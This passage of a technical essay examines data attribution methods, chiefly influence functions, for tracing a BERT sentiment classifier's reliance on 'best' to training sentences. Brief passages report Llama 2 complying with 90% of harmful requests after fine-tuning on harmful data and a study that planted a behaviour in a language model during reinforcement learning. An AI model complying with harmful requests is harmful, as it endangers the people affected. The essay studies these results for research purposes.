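At step 0, the score is the dot product of two gradients, and text 4 has no influence on "best". Its indirect effect appears only in later steps, so stopping the recursion early underestimates indirect effects.

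The recursion can diverge if the loss curves too steeply in some direction, so users divide the Hessian by a scaling factor. It also fails if the loss curves downwards, as it can in a network. Damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of *H*, remedies this but changes the influences. With λ = 0.25 in the linear model, they become +0.22 for texts 1 and 2, −0.29 for text 3 and −0.15 for text 4, so texts 3 and 4 no longer tie. As λ grows, *H* matters less, and the ranking approaches that of step 0.

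Han and colleagues ran the recursion once, for 2,500 steps with 8 examples per step. They set the damping term to 0.003 so that the recursion would converge in a reasonable time, and used a scaling factor of 10,000. These settings suggest that their Hessian had little effect in many directions. Without damping, each step removes *c*/10,000 of the remaining error in a direction with curvature *c*. After 2,500 steps, about *e*^(−*c*/4) of the error is left, which is under 1% for a curvature of 20 but 90% for a curvature of 0.4.

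If they added the damping before scaling, it was too small to change this. If they added it afterwards, the recursion would converge everywhere, as they report it did, but the damping would be 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 on the original scale. In both cases the calculation treats all directions with curvature well below 4 almost alike, so along those directions the result is close to a plain dot product of gradients.

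The computation took about 10 minutes per test input for 10,000 training examples on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. At that rate, tracing all of the roughly 90 errors made by Meng and colleagues' sentiment model would take about 15 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of training examples, tracing a single error through all 393,000 pairs in MNLI would take more than six hours. Meng and colleagues call their method time-efficient, by which they mean faster than retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews newer ways to estimate the product with the inverse Hessian.

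### The five sentences behind "best"

Of the five training sentences that Meng and colleagues traced for the film review, two are likely sources of the error because they use "best" as plain praise: "another best of the year selection" and one about "a terrific b movie – in fact, the best in recent memory". A third, about *Mr. Deeds*, uses "in the best way" as praise. The sentence with "greatest" doesn't contain "best", but it could have influence because the network represents the two words similarly, so that changing the parameters that handle one also affects the other. It could also have influence indirectly, as text 4 does in the linear model.

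The most interesting sentence for a diagnosis opens with "the best way to describe it", then compares a film to *Magnolia* and *Mulholland Drive*. If its label is positive, it may have taught the model that even "the best way to" signals praise. Meng and colleagues don't print the labels, so a reader would have to look the sentence up in SST to check.

A keyword search for "best" would have found four of the five. The lists for other words look similar. For "loved" in the correctly classified "i loved it!", four of the five sentences that the method found for BERT contain "love" or "loved", and the fifth is "i like this movie a lot!". Influence might still help rank the sentences, since a keyword search would return them in no useful order, but Meng and colleagues don't compare the two. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) runs a keyword ranking, BM25, alongside the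 gradient methods.

The lists also show only one end of the ranking. At the minimum, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero, and so do their influences, as in the linear model. If some examples raise the saliency of "best", others must therefore lower it. Unfavourable reviews containing "best" would probably be among those that lower it. If hardly any appeared there, the training set may have too few of them to teach the model the idiom. Han and colleagues print examples from both ends.

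### Cheaper substitutes

Most of the methods that need less compute simplify the Hessian or leave it out. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) groups them by how they measure influence. The simplest take the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient (Grad-Dot) or the cosine of the angle between them (Grad-Cos). The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so examples with a high loss can't dominate the ranking just because their gradients are large.

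TracIn sums such dot products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The method follows from the training rule, since a step on example *z* with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇θ*L*(*z*) and therefore changes the saliency *s* by about −η∇θ*s* · ∇θ*L*(*z*). All three methods can trace saliency if ∇θ*s* replaces the gradient of the test loss.

Representation similarity compares the network's internal vectors for the test text and for each training text. It uses neither the training label nor the saliency, so it can't trace a saliency score. The linear model shows what each method misses, with the two features serving as the internal vector:

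| Method | Texts 1 and 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Can trace saliency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with and without the text | +0.133 | −0.200 | −0.200 | Yes |
| Influence function | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | Yes |
| Gradient dot product | +0.20 | −0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| Gradient cosine | +1 | −0.71 | 0 | Yes |
| Representation similarity (cosine) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | No |

The gradient methods give text 4 a score of zero, as TracIn would at every checkpoint, because a text without "best" never directly changes that word's weight. Representation similarity ranks text 3 as fairly relevant but can't show that training on it had the opposite effect on the model.

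*Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) gives another way to link words to training texts by similarity. For each layer, the method finds the 75 training texts with the most similar internal vectors and measures the share that have the predicted label. A word's importance is how much this share drops when the word is removed. Wallace and colleagues tested the method on 66 favourable sentences with phrases like "terribly impressive", where "terribly" only adds emphasis. With words ranked from the most negative, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 under gradient × input and 7.9 under the neighbour method.

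That looks promising for "best", another word whose usual sentiment misleads. But Wallace and colleagues also replaced the model's softmax with a vote among the neighbours. Although accuracy hardly changed, the scores explain the vote rather than the original classifier, which may still have treated "terribly" as negative.

*Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) introduces turn-over dropout, which needs no gradients after training. Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. In turn-over dropout, each training example always switches off the same half, so it updates only the other half. To estimate the example's influence, they run the test text through both halves and subtract the losses. This took 35 seconds for 10,000 examples, compared with the 10 minutes of Han and colleagues. One could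 instead compute the saliency of "best" in each half and subtract those values, which would require a backward pass per half but no second derivatives.

However, the method can't diagnose an existing model, because developers have to train the classifier this way from the start. In Kobayashi and colleagues' sentiment experiments, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, and from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. They applied the method to small added modules and the output layers because training became unstable when they used it on all of BERT's layers.

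EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it layer by layer. The gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs with the gradients at its outputs, so EK-FAC estimates one small matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and builds the layer's curvature from the two. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the two matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers, compared with about 350 billion in the full Hessian. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along its main directions. The approximation doesn't depend on the test text, so the same fit can be reused for every error, and for saliency as well as loss.

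This is the main saving compared with LiSSA, which starts again for each test text. Liu and colleagues measured it on a language model with 410 million parameters, using 1,024 training sequences of 512 tokens and one A40 graphics card. These are the times for their own library, with uncompressed gradients:

| Method | One query | 16 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 45 seconds | 58 seconds |
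| EK-FAC | 223 seconds | 230 seconds |

With EK-FAC, each extra query took about half a second. Kronfluence, an older library, took 347 and 360 seconds. The queries were language-modelling losses, so saliency would require the extra backward pass for each one.

Large jobs still take a lot of compute, and leaving out the Hessian does not always reduce it much. In the main configuration of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which used a model of 130 million parameters, EK-FAC took 39 hours per model on an A100, and exact TracIn, which leaves out the Hessian, took 28. Both methods have to compute a gradient for every training document.

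Storing these gradients would avoid computing them again, but for 10,000 examples and 28 million parameters they would take up about 1.1 terabytes. TRAK and LoGRA therefore compress gradients with random projections. One could compress a saliency gradient in the same way and compare it with the stored ones.

Some evaluations also average over several models. For QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) used 20 training runs for TracIn, with five checkpoints each. Averaging over 20 models takes more compute, and it describes the typical effect of the training data, while the mistake with "best" came from one model and may be specific to it.

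Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, avoided a separate pass over the training data by recording compressed gradients during training. This added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, both fine-tuned through small added modules. On SST-2, however, Nautival could not distinguish any of the methods from a low noise ceiling, so those results were uninformative.

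## How reliable the tracing is

The influence formula is exact for a tiny change in the weight of one training example if the loss is strictly convex, so that only one set of parameters minimizes it, and training has reached that minimum. Predicting the effect of deleting examples also requires the deletion to be a small change. Fine-tuned networks violate the first two conditions, and realistic deletions often violate the third.

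Han and colleagues fitted about 28 million of BERT's parameters to 10,000 sentences. Many different settings of so many parameters fit so few sentences about equally well, and the starting point partly determines which one training reaches. Training was also short, at about 940 updates (three passes over the data in batches of 32). Koh and Liang trained a tiny image network for 500,000 updates, and it still had not converged. Deleting one of the 10,000 sentences is a small change, and the weight the model gives to "best" may depend on hundreds of them.

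Koh and Liang argued that the estimates are still useful. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in their network's loss had a correlation of 0.86. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Han and colleagues add that stopping early may shift every influence by the same constant, which would leave the ranking intact, but experiments are needed to show whether the ranking holds for BERT.

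### Removing influential examples from BERT's training set

Han and colleagues ranked the training examples by their influence on the label the model predicted for each test text. They then removed 10% of the training set, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence in that label. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Examples removed | Sentiment, change in points | Inference, change in points |
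|---|---|---|
| Most positively influential | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
| Most negatively influential | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Least influential | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

Removing any training examples can change the model's confidence, so the fair comparison is with random removal. Removing the most positively influential examples lowered confidence by 4.3 points more than random removal did on sentiment and by 11.8 points more on inference. Removing the most negatively influential examples left confidence about 1.9 points higher than random removal did on both tasks. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, and Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave reliably for BERT on these tasks.

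Part of the effect could come from a change in the balance of labels. Suppose that all 1,000 removed sentences have the predicted label and that the training set was evenly split. That label then has 4,000 examples against 5,000 for the other, which in a well-calibrated model multiplies its odds by 0.8. A confidence of 0.70 would fall to 0.65, whatever the sentences contain. If a third of the inference pairs are entailments, removing 1,000 entailments multiplies the odds of that label by 0.7, and a confidence of 0.70 falls to 0.62. Removing 1,000 random examples with the same label would show how much of the effect comes from label balance, but the experiment doesn't include this comparison.

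The test also shows only that the top 1,000 training examples matter as a group, whereas a diagnosis relies on a few of them. Meng and colleagues, for example, list the top five for the word "best". A ranking can be right on average over 1,000 examples and still have the wrong five at the top.

### Whether saliency and influence agree

Tracing a salient word to training examples makes sense only if the word is related to the influential examples. As described earlier, training sentences that contained the most salient word tended to have more influence in the sentiment task, but not in the inference task. Han and colleagues' other test removes a word from the test text and re-ranks the training examples. They also ran it on words that count against the prediction. The table shows how many of the top examples stayed at the top.

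| Word removed | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Middling saliency | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Removing the strongest evidence for a prediction should disturb the ranking most, because it can change the prediction. This happened on sentiment, but on inference the ranking changed more when the strongest evidence against the prediction was removed, although that should only make the model more confident. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods are consistent on sentiment but may give very different accounts of the same inference example.

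The agreement on sentiment is reassuring but limited evidence, because both scores start from the same loss for the predicted label and could share an error. The disagreement on inference does not show which of the two is wrong, but it makes Meng and colleagues' procedure hard to justify there, since it passes only a single salient word to the tracing step.

### Measuring lexical overlap among influential examples

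For inference, Han and colleagues looked for a property of whole training pairs instead. They took one test pair at a time and plotted each training pair's influence, in standard deviations, against its lexical overlap. Then they fitted a curve:

overlap = *a* · influence² + *b* · influence + *c*

A positive *a* means that overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking, among the examples that most support the prediction and those that most oppose it. Both ends matter because a strongly opposing example also affects the prediction. The same curve can be fitted for negation.

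| Test pairs | *a* for overlap, in thousandths | *a* for negation, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | +3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | +3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | +0.65 | – |
| HANS entailments, original | +3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | +0.53 | +0.27 |

The coefficients multiply the square of influence, so even a small one can have a noticeable effect when influence is far from the mean. At five standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.00328 adds 25 × 0.00328, or about 8 percentage points of overlap. The much lower coefficient for ordinary MNLI pairs suggests that the model relies less on overlap outside HANS. When Han and colleagues negated the hypothesis, for example by changing "saw" to "did not see", the coefficient for overlap fell sharply and the one for negation turned positive.

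In the first two rows, overlap was just as common among the influential examples when the model predicted non-entailment, even though overlap suggests entailment. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognized the overlap. But a model can recognize a feature without basing its answer on it, and they warn that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. Likewise, finding "best" in four of five traced sentences is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it.

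A training text may not even need to contain a word to influence that word's weight. In the four-text linear model used earlier, the text containing only "lowering" influenced the weight of "best" as much as any text that contained "best".

### Fragile in deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found that they matched less closely as networks became deeper and wider. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network of about 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard deep image network.

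Weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, also made a large difference. For a small network that classified irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it. But three of the five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had higher correlations without the penalty.

For each network, Basu and colleagues tested the estimates on the image with the highest loss and on an image with a middling loss. The estimates were better for the high-loss image in nine of eleven comparisons, equal in one and worse in one. This is mildly encouraging for error analysis, because misclassified texts also have high losses. However, each comparison used only one image of each kind, and none of the experiments used text.

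On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both correlations were below 0.15. Inaccurate influence estimates may be only part of the reason. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.68. The effect of removing a single photograph would probably be too small to detect against a change that large.

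### An answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes changes near the trained parameters.
2. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
3. Further training would change an unconverged model even if nobody removed an example.
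4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

Across image, regression and language-modelling tasks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the estimates are reasonably accurate for a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if you raised its loss on one example slightly while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training set close to their current values.

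The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss under each procedure, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
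| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The low correlations in the first column are weaker evidence against the tracing than they appear, because Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples chosen at random, and most random examples have almost no effect to predict. Basu and colleagues tested the 40 most influential examples and found higher correlations. They also found that starting from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters gave similar results, which conflicts with the importance Bae and colleagues give to the first source. The PBRF column is more persuasive because the same 20 examples gave much higher correlations there.

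Under the PBRF reading, the list of sentences for the film review means that making the finished model partly forget them, with everything else held steady, would make it rely less on "best". A classifier trained without those sentences might still rely on "best" just as much. That limitation is acceptable for someone who wants to understand one trained model, but not for someone who plans to delete the sentences and retrain.

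Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different interventions, and an estimate for one doesn't justify another. They describe an experiment by Coalson and others on a toxic language model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%, while scoring individual tokens led to a much more effective repair. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

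### Random seeds and large gradients

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting values and the order of the examples differ. This variation can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 training examples on a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, it used one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example.

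Many evaluations remove random subsets instead of single examples, since larger changes are easier to detect. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the correlation between the outputs a tracing method predicts for these subsets and the average outputs of the retrained models. With few seeds, noise in the retrained models lowers the score and makes the method look worse than it is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* estimates this noise and corrects for it. This matched the accuracy of the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings, including on BERT.

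The scores vary less than the retraining results might suggest. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints for models of tabular data. On its stability scale, influence functions reached 0.85, TracIn 0.80 and TRAK 0.78. But two stable methods can still disagree about which examples matter, so a stable ranking is not proof of a correct one.

A list can also be stable without identifying the training data that caused the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a language model during reinforcement learning and tried to trace it to the training steps responsible. The tracing methods found these steps at more than four times the chance rate. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best tracing method on two of three seeds. When Nautiyal compared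 individual responses within the same steps, tracing appeared to work on some seeds but not others.

This study had a single author and examined a different kind of training, but its control is easy to copy. If the sentences traced for "best" also top the lists for unrelated words, they may rank high because the model fits them badly.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all beat chance even when computed on networks with random parameters. Such networks have learned nothing, so the scores must come from the data and the architecture. A tracing method should therefore do clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained copy before anyone concludes that it reveals what the model learned.

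### Large language models and newer estimators

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with about 7 billion parameters, by training small added modules. In a task with five emotions, the top-ranked training example had the same emotion as the test text in 27% to 44% of cases, depending on the model and the influence method. When the researchers ranked examples by comparing the models' internal vectors instead, the emotions matched in 89% and 92% of cases.

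That test favours similarity because it assumes that the most influential example must have the same label. The experiment with harmful training data is stronger evidence. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on a mixture with 8% harmful examples, but with fewer than 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples caused the compliance. Yet for this model the influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7% of cases, and two of the three methods in less than 1%. Picking at random would have done better, which suggests that a few harmless examples dominated most of the lists.

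Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the inverse-Hessian product, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in the model's behaviour. In most of their tests, however, LiSSA scored almost the same as a plain product of gradients, so the inverse-Hessian product may have had very little effect, perhaps because of LiSSA's settings.

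*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already applied a faster approximation to even larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and found its estimates competitive with those of much slower iterative methods. This result doesn't show that the training examples it ranks highest are the real causes of a model's output.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the causes more directly on small language models. They trained one model on a corpus that included examples of a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and another on the same corpus without those examples. If only the first model handled the property correctly, the removed examples were a known cause, and a good tracing method should find them. The examples that the tracing methods identified as influential were relevant on average but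 did not always contain the property. How often they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the method.

Other estimators follow the training run step by step, so they need not assume that it reached a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues name SOURCE and MAGIC, which could match retraining more closely but are hard to apply to many test texts at once. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, used a related approach to estimate the effects of whole training stages. For a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, their estimates had correlations of 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 with the results of retraining that skipped one of three stages. A stage contains far more data than a single sentence, so its effect is easier to estimate, but the estimate gives little information about which sentence led the model to rely on "best".

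Newer estimators still need settings such as damping strength, and choosing these by retraining takes a lot of computation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) used 50 retrained models in its evaluation for each experiment.

### One approximation on top of another

The retraining tests above all measured model outputs, such as predictions or losses. Meng and colleagues instead trace a word's saliency, which is itself an approximation. Gradient × input estimates the effect of removing the word, and the influence function estimates how that saliency would change if a training example were removed. The second estimate can magnify errors in the first.

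Suppose "best" adds tanh(*a*) to the positive logit, where *a* is a parameter that favourable training sentences raise. Tanh rises steeply at first and levels off near 1. At a fraction *m* of its full strength, the word adds tanh(*am*). The last two columns show how fast the effect of removing the word and the word's gradient × input change as *a* rises.

| *a* | Effect of removing "best" | Gradient × input | Rate of change of the effect | Rate of change of gradient × input |
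|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | +0.79 | +0.42 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | +0.42 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.14 | +0.07 | −0.20 |

When *a* is 1, the saliency score has the right sign but is too small, and its rate of change has the wrong sign. A training sentence that made the model rely more on "best" would therefore appear among those that made it rely less, even with an exact Hessian and a fully converged model. Tracing the logit instead of the probability, as advised earlier, doesn't help because the flattening happens inside the network. Tracing the effect of removing the word avoids the problem.

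Sharp corners cause a related problem. Koh and Liang's influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of training examples when the loss was made of two straight lines, because the second derivative doesn't depend on how close an example is to the corner. Rounding off the corner raised the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95. BERT's activation function is smooth, but many networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner, and saliency tracing differentiates through it twice.

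Some indirect evidence supports tracing something narrower than the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues report a finding by Kowal and others that influence on the loss tends to surface examples related to generic concepts in the test text, while influence on a chosen concept finds the relevant trait more directly. Saliency is also narrower than the loss, but it is a gradient rather than a concept's representation inside the network, so this result does not validate influence on saliency.

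### Associations that come from pretraining

The ranking cannot include anything from pretraining. The formula's assumptions make this limit easy to miss, because if the loss were strictly convex and training reached its minimum, the starting point would not matter and the fine-tuning data alone would determine the weight of "best".

With a short training run, the starting point matters. If "best" has a weight of 0.6 after pretraining and the fine-tuning data alone would take it to 0.9, stopping halfway gives a weight of 0.75, of which 0.3 is left over from pretraining and 0.45 comes from fine-tuning. An influence function can rank the fine-tuning sentences that contributed to the 0.45, but its output doesn't show the 0.3. Fine-tuning didn't change the embeddings or the first eight layers of Han and colleagues' model, so whatever those contribute to how the model treats "best" comes from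 pretraining.

One check is to fine-tune again without any sentence that contains "best". If the new model still treats the word as praise, those sentences were not needed. Pretraining is then a likely source, but the model could also have generalized from "greatest" or "finest". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar result for grammar by Misra and Mahowald, in which language models learned a rare construction from related ones after every example of it had been removed.

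Stage-by-stage estimates could in principle divide the credit between pretraining and fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues' text experiments compare only stages within fine-tuning. Their theory suggests that pretraining would be harder, because their upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates between the start of a stage and the end of training. If the limit grew by 0.1% per update, it would be about 2.6 times larger after 940 updates and about 22,000 times larger after 10,000. The real error may be far below the limit, but the guarantee is weakest for the earliest stages of training.

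## Finding the responsible words inside training examples

Four of the five training sentences traced for the film review contain "best", but other words in them may have mattered more. One compares a film to *Magnolia* and *Mulholland Drive*, and the titles of these two admired films might have had an effect. The third step in *Pair the Dots* therefore gives each word of a training example its own score.

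To score a word, Meng and colleagues replace it with UNK, a token that stands for an unknown word. They keep the example's label and compute the influence again:

word score = *I*(*z*, *s*) − *I*(*z* with the word replaced, *s*)

Here *I*(*z*, *s*) is the influence of training example *z* on the saliency *s* of the test word, so a positive score means the training word adds to that influence. The ranking step has already done the slow part, computing the vector *H*⁻¹∇θ*s*, so each word requires only one more gradient. The paper also gives a formula for the effect of the replacement itself and treats it as equivalent, but that formula has the opposite sign, so ranking by it would put the responsible words last.

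The marked words can reveal a confusion that is easy to miss in a list of sentences. For the review "i loved it!", one of the five training sentences traced for a TreeLSTM (an older type of network that follows a sentence's grammatical structure) is about "an ideal love story". The marked word is "love", and Meng and colleagues conclude that the network confused two senses of the word. The list traced for BERT contains no such sentence.

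A marked word is less informative when the influence comes from a sentence's structure. Another test review calls a film vulgar and mean and ends "but i liked it". Several of the training sentences traced from this review also use "but" to move from criticism to praise, yet the marked words in two of them are "enjoyable" and "good".

Meng and colleagues print such words for three test sentences. They also use the score to choose which words to change in their experiments with altered training texts. Because they try five randomly chosen words in those experiments too, the results do not show how well the score works on its own.

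### Erasing a word or taking a gradient

Instead of erasing words, one can differentiate the influence with respect to the training example's embeddings, ∇ₓ*I*(*z*, *s*). Koh and Liang introduced this derivative to find small changes to training images that would cause errors. One backward pass gives a vector for every word in the example. As before, each vector has to be turned into a score by taking its sum, its norm or its product with the embedding.

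The four-text linear model from earlier shows how the scores differ. Its third text, labeled −1, contains "best" and "lowering" and has an influence of −0.32 on the weight of "best". The table shows how much each word in this text contributes to the weight of "best", with all influences divided by 4, the number of texts. The retraining row gives the weight with the word in the text minus the weight without it.

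| Method | "best" in text 3 | "lowering" in text 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the word | −0.20 | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Word score by erasure | 0.00 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Gradient of the influence × input | −0.32 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Split of the training gradient | −0.16 | +0.08 | −0.08 |

The value for "lowering" is large because the word limits how much text 3 lowers the weight of "best". Without it, text 3 would be the single word "best" with a negative label. The model scores that text at +0.8, far from −1, so training on it would sharply reduce the weight of "best". With "lowering" present, that word accounts for the negative label and "best" keeps most of its weight. Similarly, a negative film review that contains "best" could change the weight of "best" only slightly if it also contains "dull" and "tedious".

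Erasure gives "best" a score of zero because text 3 without "best" is identical to text 4, and both texts have an influence of −0.32. Retraining shows a real effect of −0.20, which the estimate misses because the formula keeps the curvature of the original four texts. The gradient gets both signs right here, but like ordinary saliency, it would fail if the influence levelled off as a word gained strength.

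Unlike the scores in the last row, those from the first three methods do not add up to the example's influence, which is −0.08 after the division by 4. They therefore don't measure what share of the influence a word accounts for.

### Splitting the influence over token positions

The split in the last row requires no change to the training text. Influence is a dot product with the gradient of the training loss, and in a linear layer this gradient is already a sum over token positions. Liu and colleagues use this fact in their library dattri-LLM. At position *t*, let **a**ₜ be the layer's input and **g**ₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights *W* is then

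∇*L* = **g**₁**a**₁ᵀ + **g**₂**a**₂ᵀ + … + **g**_T**a**_Tᵀ

where *T* is the number of tokens. Each term belongs to one position, so each position has an exact share of the layer's influence. The split also works with the inverse Hessian, because influence is linear in the training gradient.

For the plain dot product of two gradients, the split goes one step further, to pairs of tokens:

∇*L*(train) · ∇*L*(test) = Σₜ Σᵤ (**a**ₜ · **a**ᵤ)(**g**ₜ · **g**ᵤ)

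with *t* running over the training text and *u* over the test text. A pair contributes a lot if the layer receives similar inputs at both positions and the two losses depend on its outputs there in similar ways. Suppose the input is (1, 0) at "best" in the test text, (0.8, 0.6) at "greatest" in a training text and (0, 1) at "film", and that every **g**ₜ · **g**ᵤ is 0.25. Then "greatest" contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and "film" contributes nothing. The split can therefore mark "greatest" as a source of the model's treatment of "best".

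Even an exact share doesn't measure the effect of deleting the word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* repeats a warning from earlier work that the input at each position already encodes the context before it. In BERT, it also encodes the context after it, so the share of "way" may include information about "best". BERT classifiers also usually compute the label scores from the vector at a start marker before the first word. In the parts of the last layer that process each position separately, the gradient is therefore nonzero only at the marker, and the split gives no information about individual words. The split is more useful in lower layers.

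### Influence through shared words

The extreme case is the embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. One can treat it as a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The product **a**ₜ · **a**ᵤ is then 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, so only words that occur in both texts contribute. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, built a method on this, called TracIn-WE. At each checkpoint, its score is

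Σ_w ∇_w*L*(train) · ∇_w*L*(test), summed over the shared words *w*

where ∇_w is the gradient with respect to the embedding of *w*. (Their formula has a minus sign in front, but the values in their examples appear to follow the convention used here, in which a positive score supports the test text's label.)

One training comment, labelled non-toxic, calls someone "too lazy to fix tags" and later says "end it. kill it now." It counts against the toxic label of two test comments that also contain "lazy" and "end". For a comment that calls its reader too lazy to remember anything, the score is −9.2, of which "lazy" contributes −7.6. For a comment that mentions lazy summer days and then advises the reader to end their life, the score is −3.45, of which "end" contributes −3.12. The same training example can therefore contribute to different errors through different words.

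The method takes context into account as well as matching words, because the gradient passes through all the higher layers before it reaches the embeddings. For the inference hypothesis "I do not like him", Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" with those in three other examples. The product of the gradients was 0.34 for "I do not like to read", which has the same label, and −0.12 for a negated sentence with a different label. It was −0.05 for a sentence with "not only", where "not" isn't a negation.

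Texts that share no words can still influence each other through the markers at the start and end of every input. In one such pair, both sentences express dislike in different words, and the markers alone contributed 1.15 to the score, which leaves no word to highlight. TracIn-WE also could never mark "greatest" in the traced sentence "one of the greatest films i 've ever seen", because that sentence shares only "of", "the", the full stop and the markers with the film review. If developers keep the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, as Han and colleagues did, the method describes embedding updates that did not happen.

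Yeh and colleagues chose the embedding layer because of a problem they call cancellation. Almost every training text uses the parameters near the output, and the texts push these parameters in opposite directions. The pushes largely cancel during training, but each still counts as influence. To compare layers, they removed the examples that most supported a test text's gold label, retrained the model for each number of removed examples (ten times on the toxicity task), and measured the average change in the gold label's score, which should drop sharply if the ranking is good.

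| Ranking method | Toxic comments | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | −0.021 | +0.006 |
| Keyword similarity × loss gradients | −0.067 | −0.090 | −0.004 |
| TracIn-WE, ten strongest positions per text | −0.099 | −0.174 | −0.198 |

The keyword method in the middle row weights shared words by their rarity and uses the network only for the size and direction of the loss. It had about two thirds of TracIn-WE's effect on toxic comments and half on news topics, but almost none on inference. Searching for a keyword such as "best" can therefore compete with influence methods in sentiment classification, but it works poorly in inference, where a single negation can reverse the label.

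The test covers rankings of whole examples, so it does not check whether "lazy" was the part of the training comment that mattered. Checking that would require erasing the word and retraining. The advantage also shrank with RoBERTa on toxic comments, to −0.038 against +0.001 for the last layer.

### When a few tokens decide

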